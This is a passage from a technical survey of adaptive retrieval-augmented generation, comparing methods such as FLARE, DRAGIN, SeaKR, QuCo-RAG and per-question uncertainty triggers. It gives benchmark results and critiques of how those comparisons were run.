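Li and colleagues had three annotators examine 100 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. The model had written incorrect tokens before the search in 33% of cases with DRAGIN and 22% with ETC. On average, DRAGIN searched 8.64 tokens later than ETC. But the second difference seems to matter little, since a version of ETC that used only first differences averaged 34.1 across four test sets with Llama-2-7B, compared with 34.4 for the full method.

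The annotators also classed 95% of DRAGIN's searches and 79% of ETC's as redundant. Li and colleagues define a search as redundant if the model could have answered correctly without it, but none of the three models in their main results answered more than 17.4% of that test set correctly without retrieval. The figures probably show the share of searches that failed to improve the answer.

ETC doesn't trigger retrieval when the model is equally unsure about several tokens in a row, because the second difference is zero. It also counts a fall in entropy as much as a rise. In the first example above, if the next token's entropy drops back to 0.2, the second difference is −1.3, a much stronger signal than the 0.5 from the rise. Some of ETC's searches may therefore come just after a doubtful token. ETC also misses a false name written with steadily low entropy, because it only detects changes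 in entropy.

### SeaKR: disagreement between hidden states

Token probabilities depend on wording as well as facts, so *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's hidden states instead. A hidden state is the list of numbers that represents a token at a given layer. Before each reasoning step, SeaKR has the model draft the step 20 times and records a middle layer's hidden state at the end of each draft. If the 20 hidden states are similar, the drafts probably mean the same thing, even when their wording differs.

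SeaKR turns this into one score by calculating the determinant of a matrix that contains the dot product of every pair of lists. For two lists, treated as vectors of length 1 with an angle φ between them, the determinant is 1 − cos²φ. This is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, so more disagreement gives a higher score. Yao and colleagues report the scores as negative numbers, presumably logarithms, and search when the score is above −6. As in FLARE, the query is a draft with the improbable tokens removed.

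SeaKR also uses the score to choose between passages. It puts each of the top three into the prompt in turn, measures the uncertainty again and keeps the passage with the lowest value. In one example, the question was whether the film director Alejandro Jodorowsky lived longer than Philip Saville. The model drafted a wrong birth date for Jodorowsky, with a score of −4.4, so the system searched. The first result, about funding for a film, gave a score of −4.37. The second contained the correct date and lowered the score to −4.91, so SeaKR chose it. Finally, SeaKR produces one answer from its reasoning steps and another from the collected passages, and returns the less uncertain of the two.

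Choosing when to search contributed little. When Yao and colleagues made the system search at every step, EM fell by 2.4 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, 0.6 on HotpotQA and 0.2 on Natural Questions, which has simpler questions. Each sample had 500 questions, so these drops represent twelve, three and one fewer correct answers. EM fell by 2.2, 1.2 and 0.8 points when the system used the search engine's first passage instead of the one that most reduced uncertainty.

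SeaKR requires a lot of computation. One check takes 20 drafts, and comparing three passages takes 60 more. Yao and colleagues run the 20 drafts in parallel, so the user waits about as long as for a single draft, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. SeaKR also needs access to hidden states, so it can't be used with closed models such as the GPT series. Finally, a passage can make the model more consistent without being true.

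### QuCo-RAG: counting names in training data

DRAGIN, ETC and SeaKR all trigger retrieval only when they detect uncertainty in the model. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which DRAGIN detected it in the wrong place. The model wrongly named Mario Camerini as a film's director, but the name had low uncertainty and did not trigger a search. DRAGIN instead assigned high uncertainty to "II", a token from the question. Weighting by attention could not help, because it only scales the entropy a token already has.

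QuCo-RAG relies on counts from the text on which a model was trained. Min and colleagues used the public training corpus of OLMo-2, a family of open models, which contains about 4 trillion tokens. The system makes two checks:

- Before the model writes, the system counts how often the names in the question occur in the corpus. If the average is below 1,000, it searches with the question.
- After each sentence, a small model extracts its claims as triples, such as (film, directed by, person). The system counts the 1,000-token stretches of the corpus that contain both names. If any pair has a count of zero, it searches and the model rewrites the sentence.

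In the Camerini example, the film and the director never appeared together, so the second check caught the error. The query for this check contains the first name and the relation but leaves out the doubtful second name.

Another example shows why the query matters. When asked for the mother of the director of *Polish-Russian War*, the model wrongly named Igor Maslennikov as the director under both FLARE and DRAGIN. FLARE searched for "Igor Maslennikov". DRAGIN searched only when the model reached the mother's name, using the query "Igor Maslennikov mother". QuCo-RAG searched at the start because the film's title is rare, and the model then named the real director, Xawery Żuławski. The model next invented a mother for him, but the two names had a co-occurrence count of zero, so QuCo-RAG searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother", which led to the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

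The counts are more useful for flagging doubtful claims than for confirming true ones. If two names never occur near each other in a huge corpus, the model has probably had little chance to learn a connection between them. But two names can occur together even when a claim linking them is false. A film and a person may appear together on many pages because the person acted in the film, and a sentence that wrongly calls this person the director would pass the check.

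Min and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 200 wrongly answered questions from each of two test sets and had GPT-5.2 mark the false sentences. The co-occurrence check had caught 95 of 183 on HotpotQA (52%) and 95 of 202 on 2WikiMultihopQA (47%). In most of the sentences it missed (68% and 59%), the names occurred together in the corpus but the model had stated the wrong relation. Adding a check for the exact phrase, including the relation, raised the share caught to 81% and 77%. EM rose by 2.4 and 2.1 points, but the number of searches also rose, by 39% and 51%.

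Since this sample contained only wrong answers, it cannot be used to estimate how often the check flags a true sentence. Such false alarms are likely when a name has several forms, such as "NYC" and "New York City", or when a fact is newer than the corpus. Names from a company's private files might always have a count of zero. Min and colleagues accept these errors because an unnecessary search does less harm than a missed falsehood. That is usually reasonable, though unnecessary searches can bring in distracting passages.

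Unlike the other three methods, QuCo-RAG needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs an index of the corpus, which takes up about 28 terabytes of disk space, or about 4 when compressed. Min and colleagues used a public online service instead of storing the index themselves.

### Comparisons with FLARE

The table combines EM scores from two papers. Su and colleagues tested Llama-2-13B-chat, and Min and colleagues tested OLMo-2-13B. Both used 1,000 questions per test set and retrieved Wikipedia passages with BM25.

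| Method | Llama-2, 2WikiMultihopQA | Llama-2, HotpotQA | OLMo-2, 2WikiMultihopQA | OLMo-2, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 18.7 | 22.3 | 28.5 | 24.4 |
| Single retrieval | 24.5 | 26.3 | 28.9 | 29.7 |
| Search every sentence | 27.0 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 14.6 |
| FLARE | 22.4 | 18.0 | 26.2 | 15.3 |
| DRAGIN | 30.4 | 31.4 | 28.5 | 19.5 |
| ETC | not tested | not tested | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| SeaKR | not tested | not tested | 29.6 | 26.2 |
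| QuCo-RAG | not tested | not tested | 41.7 | 35.0 |

FLARE scored lower than single retrieval in all four columns, and on HotpotQA it was also worse than no retrieval. But in both papers the best-scoring method was the one the paper proposed. DRAGIN beat single retrieval by 5.1 points on HotpotQA when its designers ran it, and trailed by 10.2 points when Min and colleagues did. Researchers proposing rival methods ran all these FLARE baselines, on models for which nobody had tuned FLARE. The size of the gaps therefore deserves little trust, but the results aren't necessarily wrong. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' independent comparison of 35 methods also found FLARE weaker than single retrieval on most test sets.

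There are also fewer separate experiments than papers. For Llama-2-7B-chat, Li and colleagues and Yao and colleagues give the same FLARE scores as Su and colleagues (14.3 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 14.9 on HotpotQA), so the matching scores are not independent replications.

These versions of FLARE probably differed from the original, judging by their search counts. Jiang and colleagues' FLARE always starts with a search, so it cannot average less than one per question. In Su and colleagues' tests it averaged 0.3 with Vicuna-13B on IIRC, a reading-comprehension set, so they must have left out the first search or not counted it. With Llama-2-13B-chat on the same set, it averaged 5.5. That was more than any other method, including one that searches after every sentence, although Su and colleagues write that FLARE needed the fewest searches on every test set. A fixed θ evidently does not carry over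 from one model to another. For DRAGIN, Su and colleagues chose a θ from 0.6 to 1.5 for each combination of model and test set, but they list no such settings for FLARE.

Su and colleagues also tested retrieval timing and query formulation separately. On IIRC with Llama-2-13B-chat, they changed only the timing, always using the last complete sentence as the query. FLARE's timing scored 12.8, compared with 15.5 for fixed-length intervals, 17.1 for every sentence and 18.7 for DRAGIN. On HotpotQA, they kept DRAGIN's timing and changed only the query. FLARE's query scored 26.2, second to DRAGIN's 31.4 and slightly ahead of the last sentence (25.5) and the full text (25.2).

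DRAGIN's lead over FLARE on HotpotQA came more from its timing than from its query. FLARE scored 18.0 with its own timing and 26.2 with DRAGIN's, and switching to DRAGIN's attention-based query as well raised the score to 31.4. This fits Jiang and colleagues' own finding that most of FLARE's benefit came from its queries. The attention-based query did not help on IIRC, where DRAGIN's timing scored 18.7 with the last sentence as the query and 18.5 with the attention-based one.

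Min and colleagues also tested two closed OpenAI models from 2025, using the OLMo-2 corpus as a stand-in for their undisclosed training data. With GPT-4.1, QuCo-RAG scored 64.6 EM on 2WikiMultihopQA and 48.2 on HotpotQA, compared with 60.0 and 38.8 for single retrieval. FLARE scored 49.8 and 38.7, lower on both benchmarks than the model without retrieval. With GPT-5-chat, QuCo-RAG scored 59.7 and 48.4, compared with 51.0 and 42.9 for single retrieval. They could not run FLARE on GPT-5-chat because of API limits.

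Some of QuCo-RAG's gain in exact match (EM) may come from how its answers are worded. Min and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. On 2WikiMultihopQA, QuCo-RAG's lead over the best alternative shrinks from 4.6 points in EM to 1.0 in F1 with GPT-4.1, and from 8.7 to 3.2 with GPT-5-chat. The F1 leads on HotpotQA are larger, at 6.1 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.0 with GPT-5-chat.

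FLARE has also done well in other researchers' tests. Min and colleagues found that it raised OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, from 55.2% to 63.4%. Only QuCo-RAG did better (66.4%), while DRAGIN and ETC brought no gain. However, FLARE generated about nine times as many tokens as QuCo-RAG.

*To Retrieve or Not to Retrieve?* (Dhole, 2025) kept FLARE's loop but triggered searches using measures of how much several sampled responses disagreed. On 25 questions, the best of these measures had an F1 of 60.5, against 53.8 for constant searching. On 75 questions, it scored 56.1 against 58.1, though it still needed only about half as many searches. These samples are too small to establish which signal is most accurate, but the reduction in searches is clear.

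### What chat tuning does to the signal

Most of the models in these comparisons are chat models, which are pretrained models tuned to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This tuning can weaken the signal that FLARE relies on.

*Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) tested FLARE on Llama-2-chat without the initial search. After trying different thresholds on its own benchmark, it used 0.006 for the 7B model and 0.02 for the 13B model, whereas Jiang and colleagues had used 0.4 and 0.8. FLARE still performed poorly, and the paper suggests that poor calibration of the chat models may be the reason. If the model always writes its most probable token, a threshold of 0.006 hardly ever triggers a search, because more than 160 tokens would have to share the probability almost equally for the top one to fall below 0.006.

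Research on calibration supports the suspicion. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that instruction tuning lowered entropy, making the models' predictions narrower, but also made those predictions fit real text less well. Both effects were stronger in larger models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the chat format, because tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from a user. FLARE and DRAGIN always measure confidence in the model's own output.

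However, overconfidence alone does not explain the low thresholds, because if tuning had only raised all the probabilities, FLARE would need a higher θ to catch the same errors. A very low θ worked best, which suggests that improbable tokens in the chat models' output were often harmless, or that the searches they triggered did more harm than good.

A developer can correct a general shift in probabilities by choosing a new threshold, but not a loss of separation between right and wrong answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found such a loss in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After further training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, correct responses still had higher average probabilities than incorrect ones, but the gap was smaller.

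Step-by-step reasoning can also make a model's confidence a less reliable signal for when to retrieve. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, even at a billion parameters or fewer, but became underconfident when they reasoned first. Multi-hop experiments usually ask for this kind of reasoning, and an underconfident model would search unnecessarily.

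Good calibration helps a model decide when to search, but the model also has to use what it retrieves, so a chat model can still outperform its base version. When Yao and colleagues ran SeaKR on both versions of Llama-2-7B, the chat version scored 31.4 EM on 2WikiMultihopQA and the base version scored 20.4. They attribute the difference to the chat version's better grasp of instructions.

### Latency and searching ahead of need

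Whatever signal triggers retrieval, these methods all pause generation while it runs, but they also differ in how many model calls they make. On HotpotQA with OLMo-2-13B, Min and colleagues counted an average of 1.8 calls per question for QuCo-RAG, 2.6 for ETC, 3.4 for FLARE, 4.3 for DRAGIN and 10.3 for SeaKR.

Two systems from 2025 try to avoid the pause by searching while the model writes. TeleRAG starts searches at fixed intervals, whether or not the model needs them. PipeRAG builds its query from text that is out of date by the time the passages arrive. For example, it might send a query at the 12th token and use the results at the 16th.

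Zhang and Pei's predictive system instead uses a small neural network to estimate, from the model's hidden states and attention, whether entropy will cross a threshold within the next ten tokens. A second component can delay the search by up to five tokens, so that "The main cause of the" can become "The main cause of the 2008 financial crisis". A third component then writes the query. If the passages arrive late, the system pauses as usual.

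Zhang and Pei compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using the same collection and retriever for each. "Pausing for each search" is their standard RAG baseline, which searches about once every 12 tokens.

| Method | HotpotQA EM | Average seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 32.8 | 2.3 |
| Pausing for each search | 69.2 | 9.2 |
| FLARE | 65.9 | 6.8 |
| DRAGIN | 67.3 | 6.4 |
| PipeRAG | 66.8 | 5.6 |
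| Predictive prefetching | 68.7 | 5.2 |

Here FLARE doubled the score of the model without retrieval and came within 1.4 points of DRAGIN. These results differ greatly from those in the earlier table, which is another reason to doubt that FLARE's failures there reflect a fixed property of the method.

Predictive prefetching kept nearly all the accuracy of the slowest method and took a little over half the time. The gain depends on correct predictions. In 48% of questions, the system failed to predict at least one need for retrieval and had to pause, which raised the average time from 3.9 to 6.6 seconds. It started a search at 21.4% of tokens, and 38.7% of these searches were false alarms, although the model later used most of the passages they returned. The small loss in accuracy came mainly from questions whose second search depends on the result of the first, because the system cannot write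 a good second query until it has that result.

The predictor identified high entropy with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.66 for current entropy. Because it predicts entropy rather than wrong answers, it makes an entropy trigger faster but no better at finding errors. It also requires access to the model's internals. With output probabilities alone, the AUROC falls to 0.66.

*Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) looks ahead using a diffusion language model, which starts from a rough version of a whole stretch of text and refines it over many steps. The system searches with these unfinished versions and replaces the retrieved passages as the text improves, so a wrong name in an early version need not determine every later search. FLARE's draft runs from left to right, so one early mistake can shape the rest of the sentence and fill the query with invented details,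 as happened with Igor Maslennikov.

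## Deciding once per question whether to retrieve

FLARE and its successors can search several times while the model writes one answer. A simpler design decides once per question whether to retrieve. The system scores the question, or a short draft answer, and compares the score with a threshold. It then either lets the model answer from parametric knowledge or retrieves once.

Deciding once per question takes less computation than checking every sentence. It is also easier to study, because researchers can run each question with and without retrieved passages and see which choice was right. The experiments in this section measure accuracy, not faithfulness.

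### Scores computed from the question

The oldest signal is the popularity of the question's subject, which does not involve the model. Alex Mallen and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models answer questions about famous subjects far better than questions about obscure ones. They measured popularity by the page views of the subject's Wikipedia article and searched only when the number fell below a threshold. QuCo-RAG's first check is similar but uses counts from the training data instead of page views. The weakness of this approach is that it scores the subject rather than the fact being asked about. A model may know which clubs a famous footballer played for but not who first coached him, yet both questions get the same score.

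Adaptive-RAG, which Soyeong Jeong and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a small language model, T5-large, to send each question down one of three routes:

- no retrieval
- one retrieval
- repeated retrieval with IRCoT, an older method in which the model writes a sentence of reasoning, the system searches with that sentence, and the two steps alternate until the model states its answer

To get training labels, Jeong and colleagues ran all three routes and labelled each question with the simplest one that gave a correct answer, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues explain. Jeong and colleagues labelled more questions by assuming that those from single-hop test sets, where one passage is enough, need one search and that multi-hop questions need several. The first kind of label depends on what one particular model could answer. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, object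 that such a classifier may not suit a different model.

*Unified Active Retrieval for Retrieval Augmented Generation* proposes a trigger called UAR, which applies four tests in a fixed order:

1. If the user asks for a search, the system searches.
2. If the request needs no facts, as with a poem, the system does not search.
3. If the answer changes over time, as with the name of a company's chief executive, the system searches.
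4. For all remaining requests, the system searches only if the model does not know the answer.

Each test is a one-layer classifier that takes the model's hidden state at the last token of the input. The model computes this state anyway, so the decision adds almost no computation. The third test can catch errors that an uncertainty score would miss, because a model may be certain of an answer that has become outdated since its training ended.

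With Llama-2-7B-chat, the classifiers for the first three tests were each right more than 98% of the time. The fourth, which judges whether the model knows the answer, was right 72.6% of the time, and fine-tuning the whole model for the task raised this only to 75.7%. This was by far the hardest of the four judgments, and it is what nearly every other trigger is designed to detect. The third classifier's score may overstate its ability, because its training data took changing facts from one dataset and stable facts from another, so it could have learned to tell the datasets apart. On FreshQA, a set of questions with changing answers that was not used in training, UAR searched for only 78.5% of questions and scored 59.7%, compared with 65.4% for constant retrieval.

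UAR did better where retrieval was harmful. On WebQuestions, a set of simple factual questions, retrieving for every question lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.0%. UAR retrieved for a quarter of them and scored 60.5%.

A system can also ask the model whether it is able to answer, without letting it write anything. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, add a yes/no prompt to the question and compute

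P(Yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the logits of the two words. Their improved version, Internal Confidence, computes the same probability at every layer and at several of the last tokens, then takes an average that gives the most weight to the final layer and token. With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.69. On science questions it made no difference (0.58 in both cases).

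### Scores computed from a draft answer

The system can instead let the model answer without documents and then score the draft. If the draft passes, the system returns it. Otherwise, the system searches with the original question and the model answers again.

The simplest scores use the entropy at each token. For a draft of T tokens with entropies H₁ to H_T,

mean entropy = (H₁ + … + H_T) / T

maximum entropy = the largest of H₁, …, H_T

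If four tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 1.6 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.6. In a long answer, one uncertain name barely changes the mean but can raise the maximum. However, like FLARE's trigger, the maximum is affected by length, because a longer answer has more chances to include an uncertain token.

Chen, Qi and colleagues use the probabilities of the chosen tokens instead:

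u = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) / T

At their strictest threshold, u = 0.001, a draft passes only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 99.9%.

Token scores of this kind cannot separate doubt about facts from doubt about wording. Semantic entropy tries to remove the doubt about wording. The system samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy over the groups:

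semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c. In the simplest version this is the share of samples in the group, though the original method weights each sample by its probability. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model usually judges. Suppose ten samples contain "New York City" four times, "NYC" three times and "Boston" three times. Treated as three different answers, they have an entropy of 1.09 nats. After grouping, the shares are 0.7 and 0.3 and the entropy falls to 0.61.

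Sampling agreement is a related idea that needs no grouping. Lexical similarity, for example, is the average similarity of all pairs of N sampled answers:

agreement = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ sim(aᵢ, aⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Ten samples give 45 pairs, and the system searches if the average is low. SeaKR applies a similar idea to hidden states. Rowen compares the model's answers in English and Chinese, or its answers with those of a second model. In tests by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, Rowen made about 29 to 80 model calls per question, depending on the version and the test set.

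Ten samples that repeat the same error have a semantic entropy of zero, so these scores also miss consistent mistakes. Disagreement between samples can mislead too, and *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) distinguishes two causes of it. The model may have seen too little about a fact, such as who coaches the small English football club Forest Green Rovers, or its training data may contain several answers that were each once correct, as with Chelsea's succession of head coaches. The paper proposes searching in the first case and reasoning for longer in the second. But longer reasoning cannot identify a coach whom Chelsea appointed after the model's training ended, and UAR's third test would rightly start a search there.

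Dey and colleagues have not yet tested this distinction. In a preliminary experiment with Llama-2-7B-chat on Natural Questions, they tried using two existing scores to decide whether to retrieve. Semantic entropy gave gains of 5.9% over never retrieving and 3.3% over always retrieving. Weighted Entropy Production Rate, a score based on token entropies, gave gains of 4.7% and 2.1%.

Finally, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, have the model return a provisional answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and the system searches if c is below a threshold τ. This needs only text output, so it works with commercial models that hide their token probabilities. Asking the model directly whether it needs a search is less promising. When Chen, Qi and colleagues tried this, Qwen2.5-7B triggered a search on 0.1% of questions, and its accuracy was practically the same as without retrieval.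 The 72B version triggered a search on 51.4%.

The table gives the number of calls to the main model. For methods that sample, it assumes that one of the N samples serves as the answer if there is no search.

| Signal | Calls without a search | Calls with one search | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity | 1 | 1 | Looking up a count |
| Adaptive-RAG | 1 | 1 | One call to a small classifier |
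| UAR | 1 | 1 | Four one-layer classifiers |
| P(Yes), Internal Confidence | 1 | 1 | One pass over a yes/no prompt |
| Mean or maximum entropy | 1 | 2 | None |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 2 | None |
| Lexical similarity | N | N + 1 | Comparing texts |
| Semantic entropy | N | N + 1 | Judging which answers mean the same |

Calls also differ in how long they take. On maths problems, where the model writes out its working, Chen, de Melo and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds per question for Internal Confidence with Qwen2.5-14B. A score based on the token probabilities of one written solution took 9.8 seconds, semantic entropy took 152 seconds and lexical similarity took 170 seconds. The two slowest methods were no better at finding the problems that the model would get wrong, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.62, against 0.67 for Internal Confidence.

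### Not knowing and being helped

All these scores are meant to detect whether the model knows the answer. But retrieval's effect on accuracy depends on whether the passages would change the answer, and whether the change would make it right or wrong. The table shows 100 invented questions, each answered once without passages and once with them.

| | Right with passages | Wrong with passages | Total |
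|---|---|---|---|
| Right without passages | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Wrong without passages | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Out of 100 questions, never searching gives 60 right answers and always searching gives 67. Retrieval corrects 15 wrong answers and makes 8 right answers wrong, for a net gain of 7. The other 77 questions have the same result either way.

Without retrieval, the model cannot correctly answer 40 questions, and searching helps with only 15 of them. For the other 25, the retriever may have missed the right passage or the model may have misread it. Suppose one trigger searches for 20 questions, all from these 25. It correctly picks questions the model cannot answer alone, but it adds no correct answers. A second trigger searches for 12 of the 15 correctable questions and 8 that the model would have got right either way. It adds 12 correct answers, even though 8 of its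 searches were unnecessary.

Chen, Qi and colleagues express the same point as a rule. A system should search when

P_ret × P_gen > P_param

where P_ret is the chance that the retriever finds the right passage, P_gen the chance that the model then answers correctly, and P_param the chance that it answers correctly on its own. If P_ret is 0.7 and P_gen is 0.85, the left side is about 0.6. A model with a 65% chance of being right should then answer without searching, even though it is far from certain. The right threshold therefore depends on the retriever as well as the model, and a better search engine justifies more searches. The rule assumes that the model always fails when the passages are inadequate. Joren and colleagues found that leading models often still answered correctly, so the break-even point is really somewhat higher.

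### The comparison of 35 methods

Moskvoretskii and colleagues carried out the broadest test of these triggers. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 500 questions from each of three single-hop test sets (Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA) and three multi-hop ones (2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue). All methods searched Wikipedia with BM25, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

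The comparison covers eight published methods (FLARE, DRAGIN, SeaKR, IRCoT, Adaptive-RAG and three versions of Rowen) and 27 general uncertainty measures. Each of the 27 measures is used to decide once per question whether to retrieve. Sixteen use token probabilities, seven mostly compare sampled answers, three use hidden states and one combines all the rest. For each measure, the researchers trained five simple classifiers to turn the score into a decision and reported whichever gave the best results, which makes the measures look somewhat better than they are.

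The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. The oracle is a hypothetical trigger that searches exactly when the model would answer incorrectly without retrieved passages.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 (0) | 17.6 (0) | 63.6 (0) | 31.8 (0) | 28.6 (0) | 10.6 (0) |
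| Always search once | 49.6 (1) | 31.2 (1) | 61.0 (1) | 37.4 (1) | 41.0 (1) | 10.0 (1) |
| FLARE | 45.0 (2.07) | 23.8 (2.08) | 64.8 (1.39) | 42.4 (2.85) | 37.2 (4.07) | 9.0 (3.10) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 (2.24) | 29.8 (2.14) | 66.6 (2.06) | 45.6 (2.92) | 43.0 (2.56) | 13.4 (3.15) |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 (0.98) | 28.6 (0.97) | 62.8 (0.54) | 45.4 (2.64) | 41.4 (2.34) | 14.0 (3.63) |
| Mean entropy | 49.8 (0.88) | 31.4 (0.95) | 65.0 (0.30) | 37.8 (0.93) | 41.0 (0.99) | 10.0 (1.00) |
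| Semantic entropy | 50.4 (0.83) | 31.6 (0.92) | 64.0 (0.24) | 37.4 (1.00) | 41.2 (0.93) | 10.2 (1.00) |
| Lexical similarity | 51.2 (0.58) | 31.8 (0.96) | 64.6 (0.22) | 37.6 (0.97) | 41.0 (0.95) | 10.0 (1.00) |
| Oracle | 60.8 (0.55) | 36.0 (0.82) | 73.6 (0.36) | 50.0 (0.68) | 46.0 (0.71) | 16.4 (0.89) |

The strongest evidence for deciding once comes from TriviaQA. Using mean entropy to decide got 20 more questions right than constant retrieval, with 70% fewer searches. It got only 7 more right than never searching, and that lead may be due to chance, because each score has a standard deviation of about 10 questions.

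On HotpotQA, the same measure searched for 99% of questions and scored the same as constant retrieval. The other measures also did little more there than retrieve every time. DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG did better on the multi-hop sets because they can search again once they have the first fact. FLARE had the same advantage on 2WikiMultihopQA, where it beat mean entropy by 23 questions, but it scored lower than mean entropy on the other five sets.

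FLARE searched more and also called the model more often, up to 5.1 times per question, compared with at most 2.0 for mean entropy. The published call counts for lexical similarity and semantic entropy are as low as those for mean entropy, but they evidently leave out the additional samples. Even so, computing all 27 measures took less than an hour, compared with about 18 hours for FLARE and DRAGIN.

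In the oracle row, a question counts as correct if the model answers it correctly either with or without passages. The oracle's lead over never retrieving is therefore the number of answers that retrieval corrected, and its lead over always retrieving is the number that retrieval spoiled.

| Out of 500 questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 81 | 56 | +25 |
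| SQuAD | 92 | 24 | +68 |
| TriviaQA | 50 | 63 | −13 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 91 | 63 | +28 |
| HotpotQA | 87 | 25 | +62 |
| MuSiQue | 29 | 32 | −3 |

These figures explain the difference between TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Skipping a search on HotpotQA helps with the 25 questions where passages turn a right answer wrong, and hurts with the 87 where they turn a wrong answer right. A trigger therefore helps only if it skips more of the first kind than the second, which a mediocre signal cannot do reliably. On TriviaQA, passages spoil more answers than they correct, so even a rough signal helps. The oracle searched for 182 TriviaQA questions, and 132 of the answers stayed wrong.

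Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured how well each score identified questions that the model would get wrong without passages. Mean entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 across test sets, compared with 0.51 to 0.62 for FLARE. SeaKR reached 0.78 on TriviaQA but fell to 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA, worse than guessing. DRAGIN ranged from only 0.46 to 0.58, yet it had the highest accuracy of all the real methods on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. That accuracy must come from its queries and repeated searches, since its scores barely indicate whether the model knows the answer. Across the methods, they found no correlation between AUROC and accuracy (−0.02).

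A trigger tuned on one kind of question may also fail on another. The researchers trained each classifier on one test set and applied it to the other five. With mean entropy as the trigger, accuracy changed by only 0.06% on average, but the effect varied by test set. Accuracy fell by 3.9% on TriviaQA, from 65.0 to about 62.4, which is below the accuracy of never searching. It rose by 7.2% on MuSiQue, but accuracy there is so low that this amounts to about four questions. The transferred triggers tended to search more often, presumably because searching is nearly always worthwhile on most of the sets.

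Popularity does about as well as the measures that require a draft. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025), which appears to use the same questions, a popularity trigger scored 63.0 on TriviaQA with 0.16 searches per question. Its average over the six sets was 38.5, compared with 38.4 for constant retrieval and 39.2 for mean entropy in the first table above.

### Comparing triggers with random searches

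A trigger can beat the model without retrieval just by searching often on a test set where searching helps. To find out whether it picks the right questions, researchers can compare it with a system that searches for equally many questions chosen at random. If N is the accuracy without retrieval, A the accuracy with constant retrieval and r the share of questions searched, the random system should score

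N + r(A − N)

On TriviaQA, with r = 0.30, the score expected from random searches is 63.6 + 0.30 × (61.0 − 63.6) = 62.8. Mean entropy scored 65.0, so its choices added about two points. On Natural Questions, lexical similarity scored 51.2 against an expected 47.5. But on HotpotQA, mean entropy scored 41.0, almost the same as the 40.9 expected from random searches.

Sah and colleagues included this control in their test of stated confidence. In July 2026 they ran GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 500 questions from each of the same six test sets, and set the thresholds on separate questions. Each collection had only 6,000 to 18,000 passages, so finding the right passage was easier than in all of Wikipedia. The table shows averages over the three models.

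| Policy | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 40.1 | 0 | 529 |
| Always search | 46.7 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Random, equally many searches | 45.9 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Stated confidence | 48.3 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Best of never and always for each question | 52.3 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

Stated confidence beat the random choice by 2.4 points on average and in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and test set. The confidence numbers were badly calibrated. Gemini's averaged 88%, but only 38% of its answers matched the reference exactly. Confidence still ranked the questions somewhat usefully. Sah and colleagues directly tested whether low confidence predicted that retrieval would improve the answer, rather than that the model was wrong, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

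The 2.4 points probably overstate the value of choosing when to retrieve. Sah and colleagues assembled the random control from answers they had already collected, whereas the confidence system used its own prompt and made new calls. With GPT-5.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA, the confidence system searched for every question, so choosing when to search could not have helped, but it still scored 1.5 points more than constant retrieval. Over all six sets, GPT-5.5 searched for 98.5% of questions and gained 1.6 points, the same as the average for all three models. Some of the advantage must therefore come from the prompt or from chance variation between runs.

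Gemini's decisions varied more, with mixed results. On TriviaQA it searched for 19% of questions and scored 76.5, ahead of both constant retrieval (74.2) and no retrieval (75.6). On Natural Questions it searched for 45% and scored 36.8, well below the 41.5 of constant retrieval, because it was too often confident about questions it needed to look up. Only three of the 18 differences between stated confidence and constant retrieval were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, two favouring stated confidence and one favouring constant retrieval.

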